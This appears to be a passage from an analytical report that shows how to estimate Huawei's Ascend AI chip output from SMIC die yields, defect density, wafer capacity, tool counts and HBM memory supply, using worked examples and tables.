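| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 percent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 percent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 percent |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 percent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 percent |
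| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 percent |

Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. They might also give each of two football teams an even chance of winning while knowing nothing about either, but with low confidence.

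ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. An official who reads "we have low confidence that the yield is likely below 30 percent" could easily think the yield is probably above 30 percent. The analyst may only mean that the evidence is thin and one good document could change the judgement.

Under these rules, a judgement about SMIC's yield might read as follows. The wording is an illustration based on CSIS's evidence, not an agency's finding.

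> In early 2025, SMIC's die yield on the Ascend 910B was likely below 30 percent, counting only fully working dies. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on a few unnamed industry sources, and a newspaper's sources gave a figure of about 40 percent. We assume our own sources excluded partly working dies. If they included them, the yield of fully working dies would be lower still.

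The first sentence names a product, a date and a test because the yield could differ if any of these changed. It uses a threshold because the chance that the yield is exactly 20 percent is close to zero. A complete assessment would also list evidence that could change the judgement, such as a factory test report or a large delivery of inspection tools.

Shared sources can inflate stated confidence. An analyst who counts five repetitions of one report as five sources will overstate the amount of evidence, and may raise a judgement from low to moderate confidence without learning anything new.

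The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, notes that the directive never defined confidence levels and that agencies have used them inconsistently. Two agencies could therefore rate the same evidence on SMIC's yield differently. That would complicate a proposal from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) to tie chip exports to an annual intelligence assessment of medium or high confidence.

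## Setting a range for an unknown yield

An analyst who cannot learn a factory's yield can still estimate a plausible range. Published yield figures for SMIC's Ascend dies in 2025 ranged from 20 to 40 percent. Part of that spread was real disagreement, but part may have arisen because people counted different dies or referred to different months.

### The dispute over 20 and 40 percent

CSIS defines yield most precisely. Its figure of 20 percent applies only to the Ascend 910B and counts only dies with no defects that reduce performance. The *Financial Times* figure of about 40 percent, which CSIS's sources rejected, dates from February 2025.

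Both figures could be right if the newspaper's sources counted partly working dies, which CSIS suggests as a possibility. For example, if 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer worked fully, 16 worked at reduced performance and 48 didn't work, the yield would be 20 percent counting only the fully working dies and 40 percent counting the partly working ones too.

A source who had seen the results for only one wafer could also mislead an analyst. For illustration, if each die on an 80-die wafer independently has a 20 percent chance of working, about four wafers in five will have between 12 and 20 good dies, or yields of 15 to 25 percent. Such variation would almost never produce the 32 good dies needed for a 40 percent yield, so it can't explain the whole dispute.

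Two banks gave figures halfway between the two disputed numbers. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC's yield to reach 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech. Mizuho, a Japanese bank, used about 30 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910 series in a research note about Nvidia, according to Saleem in *Mizuho*. The banks may have averaged figures already in circulation, so before treating their figures as extra evidence, an official should ask whether they had their own contacts at SMIC. Morgan Stanley's number is also a forecast for December, so it could be right even if the yield in February was 20 percent.

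### Which dies to count

The output formula needs the share of dies that end up in finished accelerators. This share depends partly on what Huawei chooses to sell, so the analyst should give partly working dies their own term:

die yield for counting accelerators = F + P × u

Here F is the share of dies that work fully, P is the share that work at reduced performance, and u is the fraction of those weaker dies that Huawei puts into products. To estimate total computing power, the analyst also multiplies uP by r, the performance of a weaker die relative to a fully working one.

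In the illustrative wafer above, F and P are both 20 percent. Assume that the weaker dies run at 80 percent of full performance. If Huawei uses none of them, the yield is 20 percent both for counting accelerators and for computing power. If it uses a quarter of them, the yield is 25 percent for accelerators and 24 percent for computing power. If it uses all of them, the figures are 40 and 36 percent.

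CSIS reports low demand for Huawei's weaker chips, so u can reasonably start at or near zero. Demand could grow if Chinese buyers became desperate for chips, and the analyst could then raise u without changing the estimate of how well SMIC's factory works. Someone who simply enters 40 percent into the formula may be unknowingly assuming that Huawei sells every weak die.

Dies can also miss their targets without being defective. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reports that four in five dies fall short for Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that relies on SMIC. Some have defects, while others don't reach the required speed or voltage, and Cambricon could perhaps sell some of them as lesser products. The report is uncertain support for the 20 percent figure, because Cambricon's dies may differ from Huawei's in size and its standards may be stricter or looser.

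### From yield to defect density

A yield percentage applies to one size of die. Defect density describes the manufacturing process, so an analyst can carry it over to other dies made in the same way. The simplest method is the Poisson model, which assumes that fatal defects land independently and at random:

Y = exp(−AD)

Y is the yield, A is the die's area in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Multiplying A by D gives the average number of fatal defects per die, and the exponential gives the chance that a die has none. For example, if dies average one fatal defect each, about 37 percent have none.

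The formula also works in reverse, since D = −ln(Y) ÷ A. The 910B die has an area of about 6.66 square centimetres, so a yield of 20 percent implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre and a yield of 40 percent implies 0.14. For both figures to be true of fully working dies, SMIC would have had to eliminate 43 percent of its fatal defects between the two measurements. (These densities, and the calculations that follow from them, are illustrations.)

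Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch, for example, may put a dozen defects on two or three dies and leave their neighbours untouched. For the same average number of defects, clustering leaves more dies clean. Du and colleagues allow for this with the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

The clustering parameter, α, is small when defects cluster strongly, and the formula approaches the Poisson model as α grows. Du and colleagues use values from 1 to 3 for a 65-nanometre process, 4 to 8 for 45 nanometres and 2 to 5 for 28 nanometres. These processes are all much older than SMIC's 7-nanometre process, and their values show no steady trend to extrapolate, so any α for Ascend dies is a guess.

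### What phone chips suggest about Ascend dies

CSIS estimates SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50 to 70 percent. If Huawei's Ascend chips are made with the same process, this range can help check the disputed Ascend yield figures.

One of those processors, the Kirin 9020, has an area of 137 square millimetres, and a 910B die is 4.86 times as large. Under the Poisson model, at the same defect density, the 910B's yield is the Kirin's yield raised to the power of 4.86, because the whole die must be free of fatal defects. If the Kirin's yield is 70 percent, the 910B's is 18 percent. If the Kirin's is 50 percent, the 910B's is only 3 percent. A 1.4-fold difference in the phone chip's yield therefore becomes a fivefold difference in the 910B's.

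The choice of model also matters. This table shows the Ascend yield implied by each phone yield, as an illustration.

| Phone yield (137 mm²) | Poisson | α = 8 | α = 2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent | 11 percent | 17 percent |
| 70 percent | 18 percent | 20 percent | 26 percent | 32 percent |

Epoch AI's figure of 12 percent for an 800-square-millimetre die matches the Poisson model. The negative binomial model with α = 2 would give 22 percent from the same 70 percent phone-chip yield. Epoch AI assumed the 70 percent, so neither result is evidence of SMIC's actual yield.

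Nothing in the table reaches 40 percent. If SMIC really did get 40 percent of 910B dies to work fully, its yield on the Kirin 9020 should have been about 80 to 83 percent, well above the range that CSIS reports. A 20 percent Ascend yield implies 64 to 72 percent for the phone chip, which fits much better. (Both ranges run from α = 2 to the Poisson model.)

This favours the lower figure, but only moderately. The phone and Ascend figures come from the same report and possibly the same people. The two kinds of chip may also tolerate different numbers of defects. CSIS doesn't specify which phone processor it means. The older Kirin 9000S measures only about 107 square millimetres, according to the hardware site 3DTested. If the 50 to 70 percent figure refers to that chip, the implied Ascend yield falls to between 1 and 11 percent under the Poisson model, or 8 to 20 percent with α = 2.

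### Putting the range on defect density

A range for defect density gives a different yield for each die size, while a yield range such as "20 to 40 percent" describes one product and may be wrongly applied to others. Using defect density also lets an analyst combine evidence from phone and AI chips. It keeps the estimates consistent, because they all fall together if SMIC's process is worse than expected.

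The table below converts several defect densities into yields with the Poisson model, again as an illustration.

| Defects per cm² | 137 mm² phone die | 400 mm² die | 666 mm² Ascend 910B die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.138 | 83 percent | 58 percent | 40 percent |
| 0.181 | 78 percent | 48 percent | 30 percent |
| 0.242 | 72 percent | 38 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.285 | 68 percent | 32 percent | 15 percent |
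| 0.506 | 50 percent | 13 percent | 3 percent |

For early 2025, a defensible range for the 910B's yield is 15 to 40 percent, with 20 percent most likely. These yields correspond to defect densities of 0.285, 0.138 and 0.242 per square centimeter, respectively. The best estimate rests on CSIS's clear definition and on rough agreement with phone yields. The 40 percent figure allows for the chance that the *Financial Times* was right about fully working dies, and the 15 percent figure allows for a source who rounded up or saw an unusually good wafer. The phone evidence is also consistent with much lower yields, but an analyst should give it less weight than a direct report about the Ascend die because it has to be extrapolated across a nearly fivefold difference in area.

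The same uncertainty about defects creates less uncertainty about yield for smaller dies. Across this range, the highest yield is 2.7 times the lowest for the 910B, 1.8 times for a 400-square-millimetre die and 1.2 times for the phone chip.

Du and colleagues draw defect density and α at random from across their ranges many times, rather than using only the end points. They calculate the number of good chips each time and look at the spread of results. They treat every value within a range as equally likely. For SMIC, an analyst who trusts CSIS more than the newspaper could instead draw values near 0.242 more often than values near 0.138.

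If the defect density comes from a reported yield, the analyst should recalculate it for every value of α. A 20 percent yield on the 910B implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre under the Poisson model but 0.37 with α = 2. Combining the Poisson density with α = 2 gives a 910B yield of 31 percent, which contradicts the reported 20 percent.

Published estimates may also be deliberately high or low. SemiAnalysis describes its assumptions about SMIC's yield and how fast it will improve as conservative, and thinks SMIC will very likely exceed them. A figure like that belongs towards the lower end of a range, and an analyst who uses it as the midpoint will probably underestimate output.

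### How yield improves and how to date a figure

Yield usually rises as engineers find and remove the causes of defects, and large dies benefit most. Under the Poisson model, eliminating half of SMIC's fatal defects would raise a 20 percent yield on the 910B to 45 percent, but a 70 percent yield on a phone chip to only 84 percent. A small improvement in phone yields can therefore indicate a large improvement in Ascend yields.

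In March 2025 CSIS expected SMIC's yield to climb well above 20 percent over time, because SMIC had just obtained more equipment and was about to process more wafers. It doubted that SMIC would match TSMC's best yields on AI chips, since TSMC had used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, a more advanced way of printing circuits that export controls keep out of China. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 30 percent by December is consistent with this view. Going from 20 to 30 percent in a year would require a quarter fewer defects. If yield rose steadily, it would average 25 percent for the year, and an analyst who applied the December figure to the whole year would overestimate output by a fifth.

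The newest widely reported figures come from Goldman Sachs, which in August 2026 estimated SMIC's yield at 23 percent for 2026, rising to 50 percent in 2030 and 75 percent in 2035. The South Korean outlets Edaily and fnnews (2026) and UDLAP's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* all carried these numbers, but they count as one estimate because they come from the same forecasting model. Goldman was forecasting the supply of wafers at 7 nanometres and below, as Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) explains. The 23 percent yield was an input to that forecast, not a measurement of the Ascend line.

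Goldman's 23 percent forecast is also hard to use without a die size. On a 910B die it would imply 0.22 defects per square centimetre. On a 137-square-millimetre phone die it would imply 1.07, and at that density fewer than one 910B die in a thousand would work. If CSIS is right, SMIC's phone yields were already at least 50 percent in early 2025, so Goldman was probably referring to large AI dies or a newer process. Edaily contrasts the forecast with TSMC yields above 90 percent, which it says depend on chip design. If the TSMC figure comes from small dies, the contrast exaggerates SMIC's disadvantage, because TSMC's 7-nanometre yield on Nvidia's large dies was only about 41.5 percent in 2020.

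Goldman's path is more informative about the pace of improvement. Under the Poisson model, it implies about 17 percent fewer defects each year until 2030 and 16 percent fewer each year after that, regardless of die size. At that pace, SMIC would take about three years to raise its yield on the same product from 20 to 40 percent. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2025 implies faster progress, which is plausible for a factory that has just received the tools it lacked.

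Old yield figures can keep circulating as if they were new. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, September 2026) presents 20 to 40 percent as the 910C's current yield, without a date or source for the figures. These are the two numbers from the dispute of early 2025, and a reader who took them for a fresh estimate would conclude that SMIC had made no progress in 18 months.

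To date a yield figure, an analyst needs to know when the factory tested the wafers, which may be long before publication. The analyst also needs to know whether the figure is an observation or a forecast, and whether it describes a year's average or its final month. The factory matters too, because learning at one site may not transfer fully to another. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong begins making Ascend dies, a single Chinese yield figure will be an average of an experienced factory and a new one.

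### A smaller die on a newer process

A yield percentage from an old chip can be badly wrong for a new one, as Huawei's change of product in 2026 shows. At the defect density that gives a 20 percent yield on the 910B, the Poisson model gives 38 percent on the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Each wafer holds 143 of these dies, compared with 80 for the 910B, so the number of good dies per wafer rises from 16 to about 54. An analyst who kept the old 20 percent would expect only 29.

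With α = 2, the smaller die would yield 33 percent, or about 47 good dies per wafer. Clustering lowers this estimate, whereas it raised the one for the step from phone chips to the 910B. The two models' estimates also differ much less than before, because the die sizes, 666 and 400 square millimetres, are fairly close. When several yield reports are available, the one for the die nearest in size is usually the best starting point.

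This calculation assumes that SMIC's defect density has stayed the same, which may be wrong. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the 950's dies on a newer process called N+3, while 7-nanometre production in early 2025 used N+2. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030 phone processor made on N+3 and found that the wires in its lowest metal layer were about 19 percent closer together than on N+2. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to build up such fine patterns in several stages, and the finer spacing requires more masks and more exact alignment between layers, which creates more chances for error.

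The analysis firm TechInsights also took apart the Kirin 9030. Its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that N+3 can produce a commercial-quality phone chip but predicts low yields on much larger AI dies, and concludes that the process won't be viable for them. That conclusion looks too strong, since Epoch AI reports that one version of the 950 was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. But a company with few alternatives may go into production despite a low yield, so mass production doesn't show that TechInsights' yield prediction was wrong.

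If N+3 has about two-thirds more defects per square centimetre than N+2 had in early 2025, the whole benefit of the smaller die would be cancelled and the yield would be back at 20 percent. If N+3 has already reached 0.138 defects per square centimetre, the best case in the earlier range, the yield would be 58 percent. An illustrative range for the 950 in 2026 is therefore 20 to 58 percent, or 29 to 82 good dies per wafer. Goldman's figure of 23 percent, if it refers to this die, would be near the bottom of that range, at 33 good dies per wafer.

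A reliable yield figure for any other N+3 chip of known size would narrow this range. The Kirin 9030, for instance, measures about 140 square millimetres. If 60 percent of its dies worked, the implied yield for the 950 would be 23 percent under the Poisson model and 30 percent with α = 2.

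## Estimating wafer capacity from tool counts

A yield figure is useful only if an analyst also knows how many wafers the factory processes. SMIC's published results combine the output of its 7-nanometre lines with its much larger output of older chips, so outsiders often estimate its advanced capacity from the number of machines it has.

### From scanners to wafers

The count usually starts with scanners, the lithography machines that shine light through a mask to print a pattern on the wafer. SMIC's 7-nanometre process uses immersion scanners, which print finer lines by putting a thin layer of liquid over the wafer. Each pass through a scanner is one exposure, and a finished wafer needs dozens. An average month has 730 hours, so:

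wafers per month = scanners × exposures per hour × 730 × uptime ÷ exposures per wafer

In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote that they had heard SMIC's first 7-nanometre factory would have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed that each scanner could make 165 exposures an hour and that each wafer needed 60. With no downtime, those inputs give 30,100 wafers a month, which matches their estimate of 30,000. The Dutch manufacturer ASML advertises uptime above 97 percent for a scanner of this type on its page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*. At 97 percent uptime, the result would fall only slightly, to about 29,200.

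The speed of the scanners is much less certain. *EUV Lithography System* (2015), a product notice, lists the same model at 275 wafers an hour. Patel and colleagues started from ASML's claim of 330 for a later model and halved it, partly because they thought ASML had assumed a low dose of light, which takes less time than a higher one.

The number of exposures is also uncertain. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC's process has more than 60 lithography layers but that only about 40 are critical, and older machines could print some of the others. This table shows, as an illustration, how many wafers a month the same 15 scanners could support with no downtime.

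| Exposures per hour | 60 exposures per wafer | 40 exposures per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 165 | 30,100 | 45,200 |
| 275 | 50,200 | 75,300 |

The highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest, so an analyst who knew exactly how many scanners SMIC had could still be as unsure about wafer capacity as about yield. The highest estimate is unlikely, though, because it requires every scanner to run at its advertised speed and older machines to print all the remaining layers.

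### How repeated patterning uses up scanner time

Immersion scanners can't print the finest parts of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure, so the factory can split a layer's pattern across several masks, exposing and etching the wafer once for each. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, the critical metal layers at 7 nanometres need three exposures with immersion lithography but only one with EUV. An immersion scanner that makes 165 exposures an hour can finish such a layer on 55 wafers an hour.

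Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* reports that, before 7-nanometre production began, ASML counted 34 lithography steps using immersion scanners, compared with nine using EUV. As an illustration, suppose those 34 steps were among the 60 exposures in Patel and colleagues' estimate. If the factory had enough EUV machines to replace them with nine EUV steps, each wafer would need only 26 immersion exposures, and the 15 immersion scanners could support about 69,500 wafers a month instead of 30,100. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a narrower comparison of roughly 19 masks without EUV and 10 with it, which covers only some layers and one patterning method.

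A lack of EUV doesn't put a fixed limit on output. Patel and colleagues say that TSMC used an early version of the same scanner to bring its 7-nanometre production above 100,000 wafers a month. But a factory without EUV needs more scanners to make the same number of wafers, and more still as the patterns get finer. If SMIC's newer N+3 process needed 70 exposures, for example, the 15 scanners could support only 25,800 wafers a month. SMIC's capacity can therefore fall when it changes process, even if it keeps every machine.

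Factories can also multiply lines without extra exposures. They print widely spaced lines once, then deposit and etch material along the edges to make more lines between them. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC does this for N+3's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors. SMIC appears to print a pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres and turn it into fins about 32 nanometres apart. This saves scanner time but takes more time on deposition and etching machines, so those machines may limit capacity before the scanners do.

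### The scarcest machine sets the limit

The analyst repeats the calculation for etching tools, deposition tools and every other kind of machine a wafer must pass through. The lowest result is the factory's capacity.

Suppose a factory has the 15 scanners above and 150 etching machines. Each etching machine handles 20 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, and each wafer needs 100 etching steps. The scanners could support 30,100 wafers a month, but the etching machines could support only 19,700, so about a third of the scanners' time would go to waste. Another scanner would add nothing to output, while ten more etching machines would add about 1,300 wafers a month. (The etching figures are invented.)

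SMIC was in a similar position in late 2024. Industry sources told CSIS in December that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month, yet it was making only about 20,000 at 7 nanometres. It had spare scanners because it had stockpiled them before Dutch export controls took effect in 2023, but it was short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement.

The gap between 85,000 and 20,000 exaggerates the shortage, because the larger figure covers both SN2, SMIC's 7-nanometre site, and SN1, which focuses on older 14-nanometre chips. SMIC had planned to divide production evenly between the two sites, which implies that SN2 had scanners for about 42,500 wafers a month. The other machines therefore limited SN2 to roughly half of what its scanners could support.

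According to CSIS's sources, the missing machines came from SiEn, Pensun and Huawei's factory in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had bought more equipment than their customers required, and some of it had never made a chip. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. By then, all the equipment SMIC wanted was running or awaiting installation at SN2.

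The transfer supported SMIC's target of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. That is more than the 42,500 implied for SN2, so CSIS thought SMIC might have started 7-nanometre work at SN1 or found a way to fit more production into SN2.

These events also provide a rough test of estimates based on scanners alone. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to install all 15 scanners by mid-2024 and reach full output of 30,000 wafers a month a few quarters later. They assumed that SMIC could freely buy the other machines it needed. In March 2025 CSIS put output at 20,000 wafers a month, a third lower. SMIC may still have been increasing production, but the shortage of other machines is a likely reason for the difference.

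### Estimates of SMIC's capacity since the transfer

SemiAnalysis's forecast of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 suggests that SMIC would come close to its target.

Reporting from 2026 gives much lower estimates. In February the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's total output of 7- and 5-nanometre-class chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The Swiss bank UBS estimates that China can start 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month across all processes at 22 or 28 nanometres and below. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* infers that SMIC's 7-nanometre lines produce considerably less than that.

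| Source | Wafers per month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 20,000 | SMIC's 7-nanometre production |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 50,000 | SMIC's 7-nanometre target for the end of 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 45,000, 60,000 and 80,000 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below in 2025, 2026 and 2027 |
| Nikkei, via TrendForce, February 2026 | Fewer than 20,000 | China's output at 7 and 5 nanometres |
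| UBS, via Tom's Hardware, 2026 | 30,000–50,000 | China's capacity at 22 or 28 nanometres and below |

Nikkei and SemiAnalysis may disagree partly because Nikkei describes output while SemiAnalysis describes capacity, and newly installed machines take time to qualify. Ordinary idle time explains very little of the gap, because SMIC reported using 93.7 percent of its capacity company-wide, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). SMIC may also have missed its target, or SemiAnalysis may have overestimated how many machines were ready.

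Huawei's production plans are consistent with both capacity figures for SMIC, 20,000 and 60,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei plans to ship 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026, each with two dies. As an illustration, with 54 good dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 75 percent, these would take only about 3,100 wafers a month. The figure of 54 assumes SMIC's defect density from early 2025. SMIC could supply that many wafers at either capacity, so an analyst should treat both figures as possible for 2026, a threefold range.

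Scanner counts are more useful for testing very ambitious plans. Nikkei's sources say China wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month within one or two years, and some say Beijing wants to add another 500,000 by 2030. At 60 exposures per wafer and 165 to 275 exposures an hour per scanner, the first goal would take 30 to 50 scanners in total, and the second would take 150 to 250 more. ASML ships about 130 immersion scanners a year worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. The first goal looks possible if China has enough of the other machines. The second would take roughly 30 to 50 percent of ASML's shipments over four years, and Chinese memory makers need immersion scanners too.

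### What a tool count can miss

Scanners are the easiest machines to count because ASML has an estimated 98.7 percent of the immersion market, so its records cover nearly every machine. But SMIC already had enough scanners in 2024, so those records could not have been used to identify what was limiting it. The machines it lacked come from several American and Japanese suppliers, and Patel and colleagues note that most of these machines can also make 28-nanometre chips. They accuse SMIC of buying tools for 28-nanometre production and using them at 7 nanometres.

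These errors can make an estimate too high or too low. Counting stockpiled machines overstates current output, though it may be a good guide to what a factory could make later. Some machines may never make chips for sale. SemiAnalysis says Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly for its own factories and partly to take apart and copy. But an analyst who misses transfers like those from SiEn and Pensun will underestimate what a factory can soon make.

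Tool counts based on export records also miss Chinese-made tools. SMIC has been running a domestic immersion scanner, and Tom's Hardware discusses an unconfirmed report of five more from another Chinese project. If those five matched the 165 exposures an hour assumed for ASML's machines, they could support about 10,000 wafers a month, but nobody has published their speed.

Capacity estimates now also need to cover companies other than SMIC. According to TrendForce, Reuters reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, aims to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, with help from domestic equipment makers. Huawei is also building its own factories.

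Counting finished accelerators wouldn't correct these errors, because many of them contain dies made by TSMC. CFR raises the possibility that TSMC made the vast majority of Ascend 910B and 910C dies and that SMIC made few or none.

### Why missing tools also lower yield

A factory can process wafers without inspecting or measuring them. A shortage of inspection tools may therefore reduce the number of good dies but not the number of wafers, because engineers discover faults later.

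Suppose a factory processes 20,000 wafers a month and one of the ten machines it uses for a certain step develops a fault. If inspectors catch the problem within a day, it affects about 66 wafers. If nobody notices until the dies fail their tests four weeks later, it affects about 1,800. (These numbers are an illustration.)

Repeated patterning makes the checks more important, because each exposure has to line up with the ones before it. ASML says its NXT:1980Di can align patterns to within 1.6 nanometres if the wafer stays on the same scanner, or 2.5 nanometres if it moves to another. On N+3 the closest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, so small errors matter. A factory with spare scanners can keep each wafer on one machine, while a busier one may have to use whichever is free.

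Yield tends to rise with volume, so an analyst should have expected both yield and wafer output to increase when SMIC received the transferred machines. For illustration, 20,000 wafers a month with 80 dies each and a 20 percent yield give 320,000 good dies a month. Raising only the wafer count to 50,000 gives 800,000, and raising the yield to 30 percent as well gives 1.2 million.

Errors in estimates of tools and yield can also be correlated. In 2023 Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC had little trouble getting equipment, and they reported a rumour that it had only about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, which would imply a yield of about 39 percent on the Ascend 910B. CSIS's sources later gave lower figures for both wafers and yield. The correlation is weaker when a new factory opens, because it adds wafers before its engineers have had time to learn how to improve yield.

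### How SMIC divides its wafers

Tool counts also can't show how much of its capacity SMIC allocates to AI chips. Phone and AI chips made on the same process use the same machines, so SMIC can switch between them without buying any equipment.

One way to estimate allocation is to work out how many wafers Huawei's phones need. Epoch AI says that these phones ship in the tens of millions. Suppose 40 million a year use a SMIC processor the size of the Kirin 9020, which fits about 459 to a wafer. At yields of 50 to 70 percent, they would take between 10,400 and 14,500 wafers a month. If SMIC processed 20,000 in total, that would leave 5,500 to 9,600 for AI chips and everything else. (The 40 million is an assumption, and each additional 10 million phones would take roughly 3,000 more wafers a month.)

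Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025 falls within that range. The bank expected at most 18,000 a month by 2027, according to Wccftech. SemiAnalysis assumes a similar maximum of 20,000 for Ascend in its baseline scenario, even though the two firms disagree about yield.

Turning these wafer counts into percentages can cause mistakes. Morgan Stanley's 7,000 wafers are 35 percent of a 20,000-wafer total, but only 16 percent of SemiAnalysis's 45,000. An analyst who applied the 35 percent to the 45,000 would get 15,750 AI wafers a month, more than twice Morgan Stanley's figure. It is safer to use a wafer count directly, or to take the percentage and the total from the same source.

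A small change in allocation can greatly change output. SemiAnalysis says that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity. That is plausible even at a 20 percent yield, because a million working 910B dies a year would take about 5,200 wafers a month, or 9 percent of the 60,000 forecast for 2026.

Huawei could free up wafers for Ascend by making fewer phones. China wouldn't run short of phones, because rivals such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still get processors from TSMC. SemiAnalysis also believes that Huawei has obtained data-centre processors and networking chips from TSMC despite the export controls, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. But Huawei's newest phone processor and the Ascend 950 both use N+3, so they compete for the same wafers, and spare capacity on the older N+2 process wouldn't directly help Huawei make either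 chip.

Cambricon also depends on SMIC, so Huawei doesn't get all the AI wafers. CSIS's sources say Huawei has enough influence over SMIC to restrict competitors' share of the wafers. If Huawei did so, output of its Ascend chips could rise while China's total output of AI chips stayed the same.

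## Memory supply and stockpiled dies as limits on output

Wafer counts, allocation and yield determine how many good dies Huawei gets from SMIC. But each accelerator also needs memory, so Huawei can finish only as many as its scarcer input allows:

finished accelerators = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per accelerator) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator)

An Ascend 910C takes two dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. Suppose Huawei has 4 million good dies and 4 million stacks. The dies could fill 2 million packages, but the memory could fill only 500,000, and 375,000 of those would survive a 75 percent packaging yield. If SMIC doubled its die yield, Huawei would have 8 million good dies and would still finish 375,000 accelerators. If the yield halved, the total would again be 375,000. (The stocks of dies and memory are invented.)

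Packaging yield still matters when memory is short. In this example, raising it from 75 to 80 percent would add 25,000 accelerators.

### The 2025 forecast of a memory shortage

Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM before US controls cut off the supply. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Samsung had sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the December 2024 announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. That is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, or 1.2 million if a quarter of the packages fail.

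SemiAnalysis expected this memory to run out by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The table compares its forecasts of Huawei's output with and without a memory shortage.

| Year | Output if every die had memory | Output with the memory available |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,175,000 | 805,000 |
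| 2026 | More than 5 million | 300,000 |

On these figures, SMIC's yield in 2026 could be a sixteenth of what SemiAnalysis assumed without reducing the number of finished chips.

An analyst can check whether a yield dispute matters by calculating a break-even yield, at which dies and memory run out together:

break-even die yield = dies per accelerator × packages the memory can fill ÷ gross dies

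Two million memory stacks would fill 250,000 910Cs, which need 500,000 good dies. For illustration, if SMIC processed 7,000 Ascend wafers a month, as Morgan Stanley estimated for 2025, it would make 6.72 million gross dies a year, and the break-even yield, at which good dies match the memory supply, would be about 7 percent; at 20,000 wafers a month, it would be below 3 percent. The disputed yields of 20 and 40 percent are both well above these thresholds, so resolving the dispute would not change the forecast for 2026.

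CFR says SemiAnalysis forecast a memory-limited total of 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's September article gives that range for 2026 and 805,000 for 2025. CFR may have used a different forecast or put the figure in the wrong year.

### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

A year later, Epoch AI published a much higher estimate for 2026, with a median of 1.5 million Ascend units. It reached this estimate by adding up the units that four supplies of memory could support.

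| Chip | Memory | Units | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | A report of Huawei's plans |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Estimated stock minus estimated use |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | Forecasts of memory production |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Unusual revenue at two distributors |

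Epoch AI gets most of its 910C figure by subtracting the memory Huawei had already used from its stockpile. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. It estimates that Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 production included about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. At an 80 percent packaging yield, these would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025 and saved part of its stockpile.

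Small errors in the starting assumptions greatly change the remainder. For example, if Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80 percent, the remainder would fall from 280,000 to 150,000.

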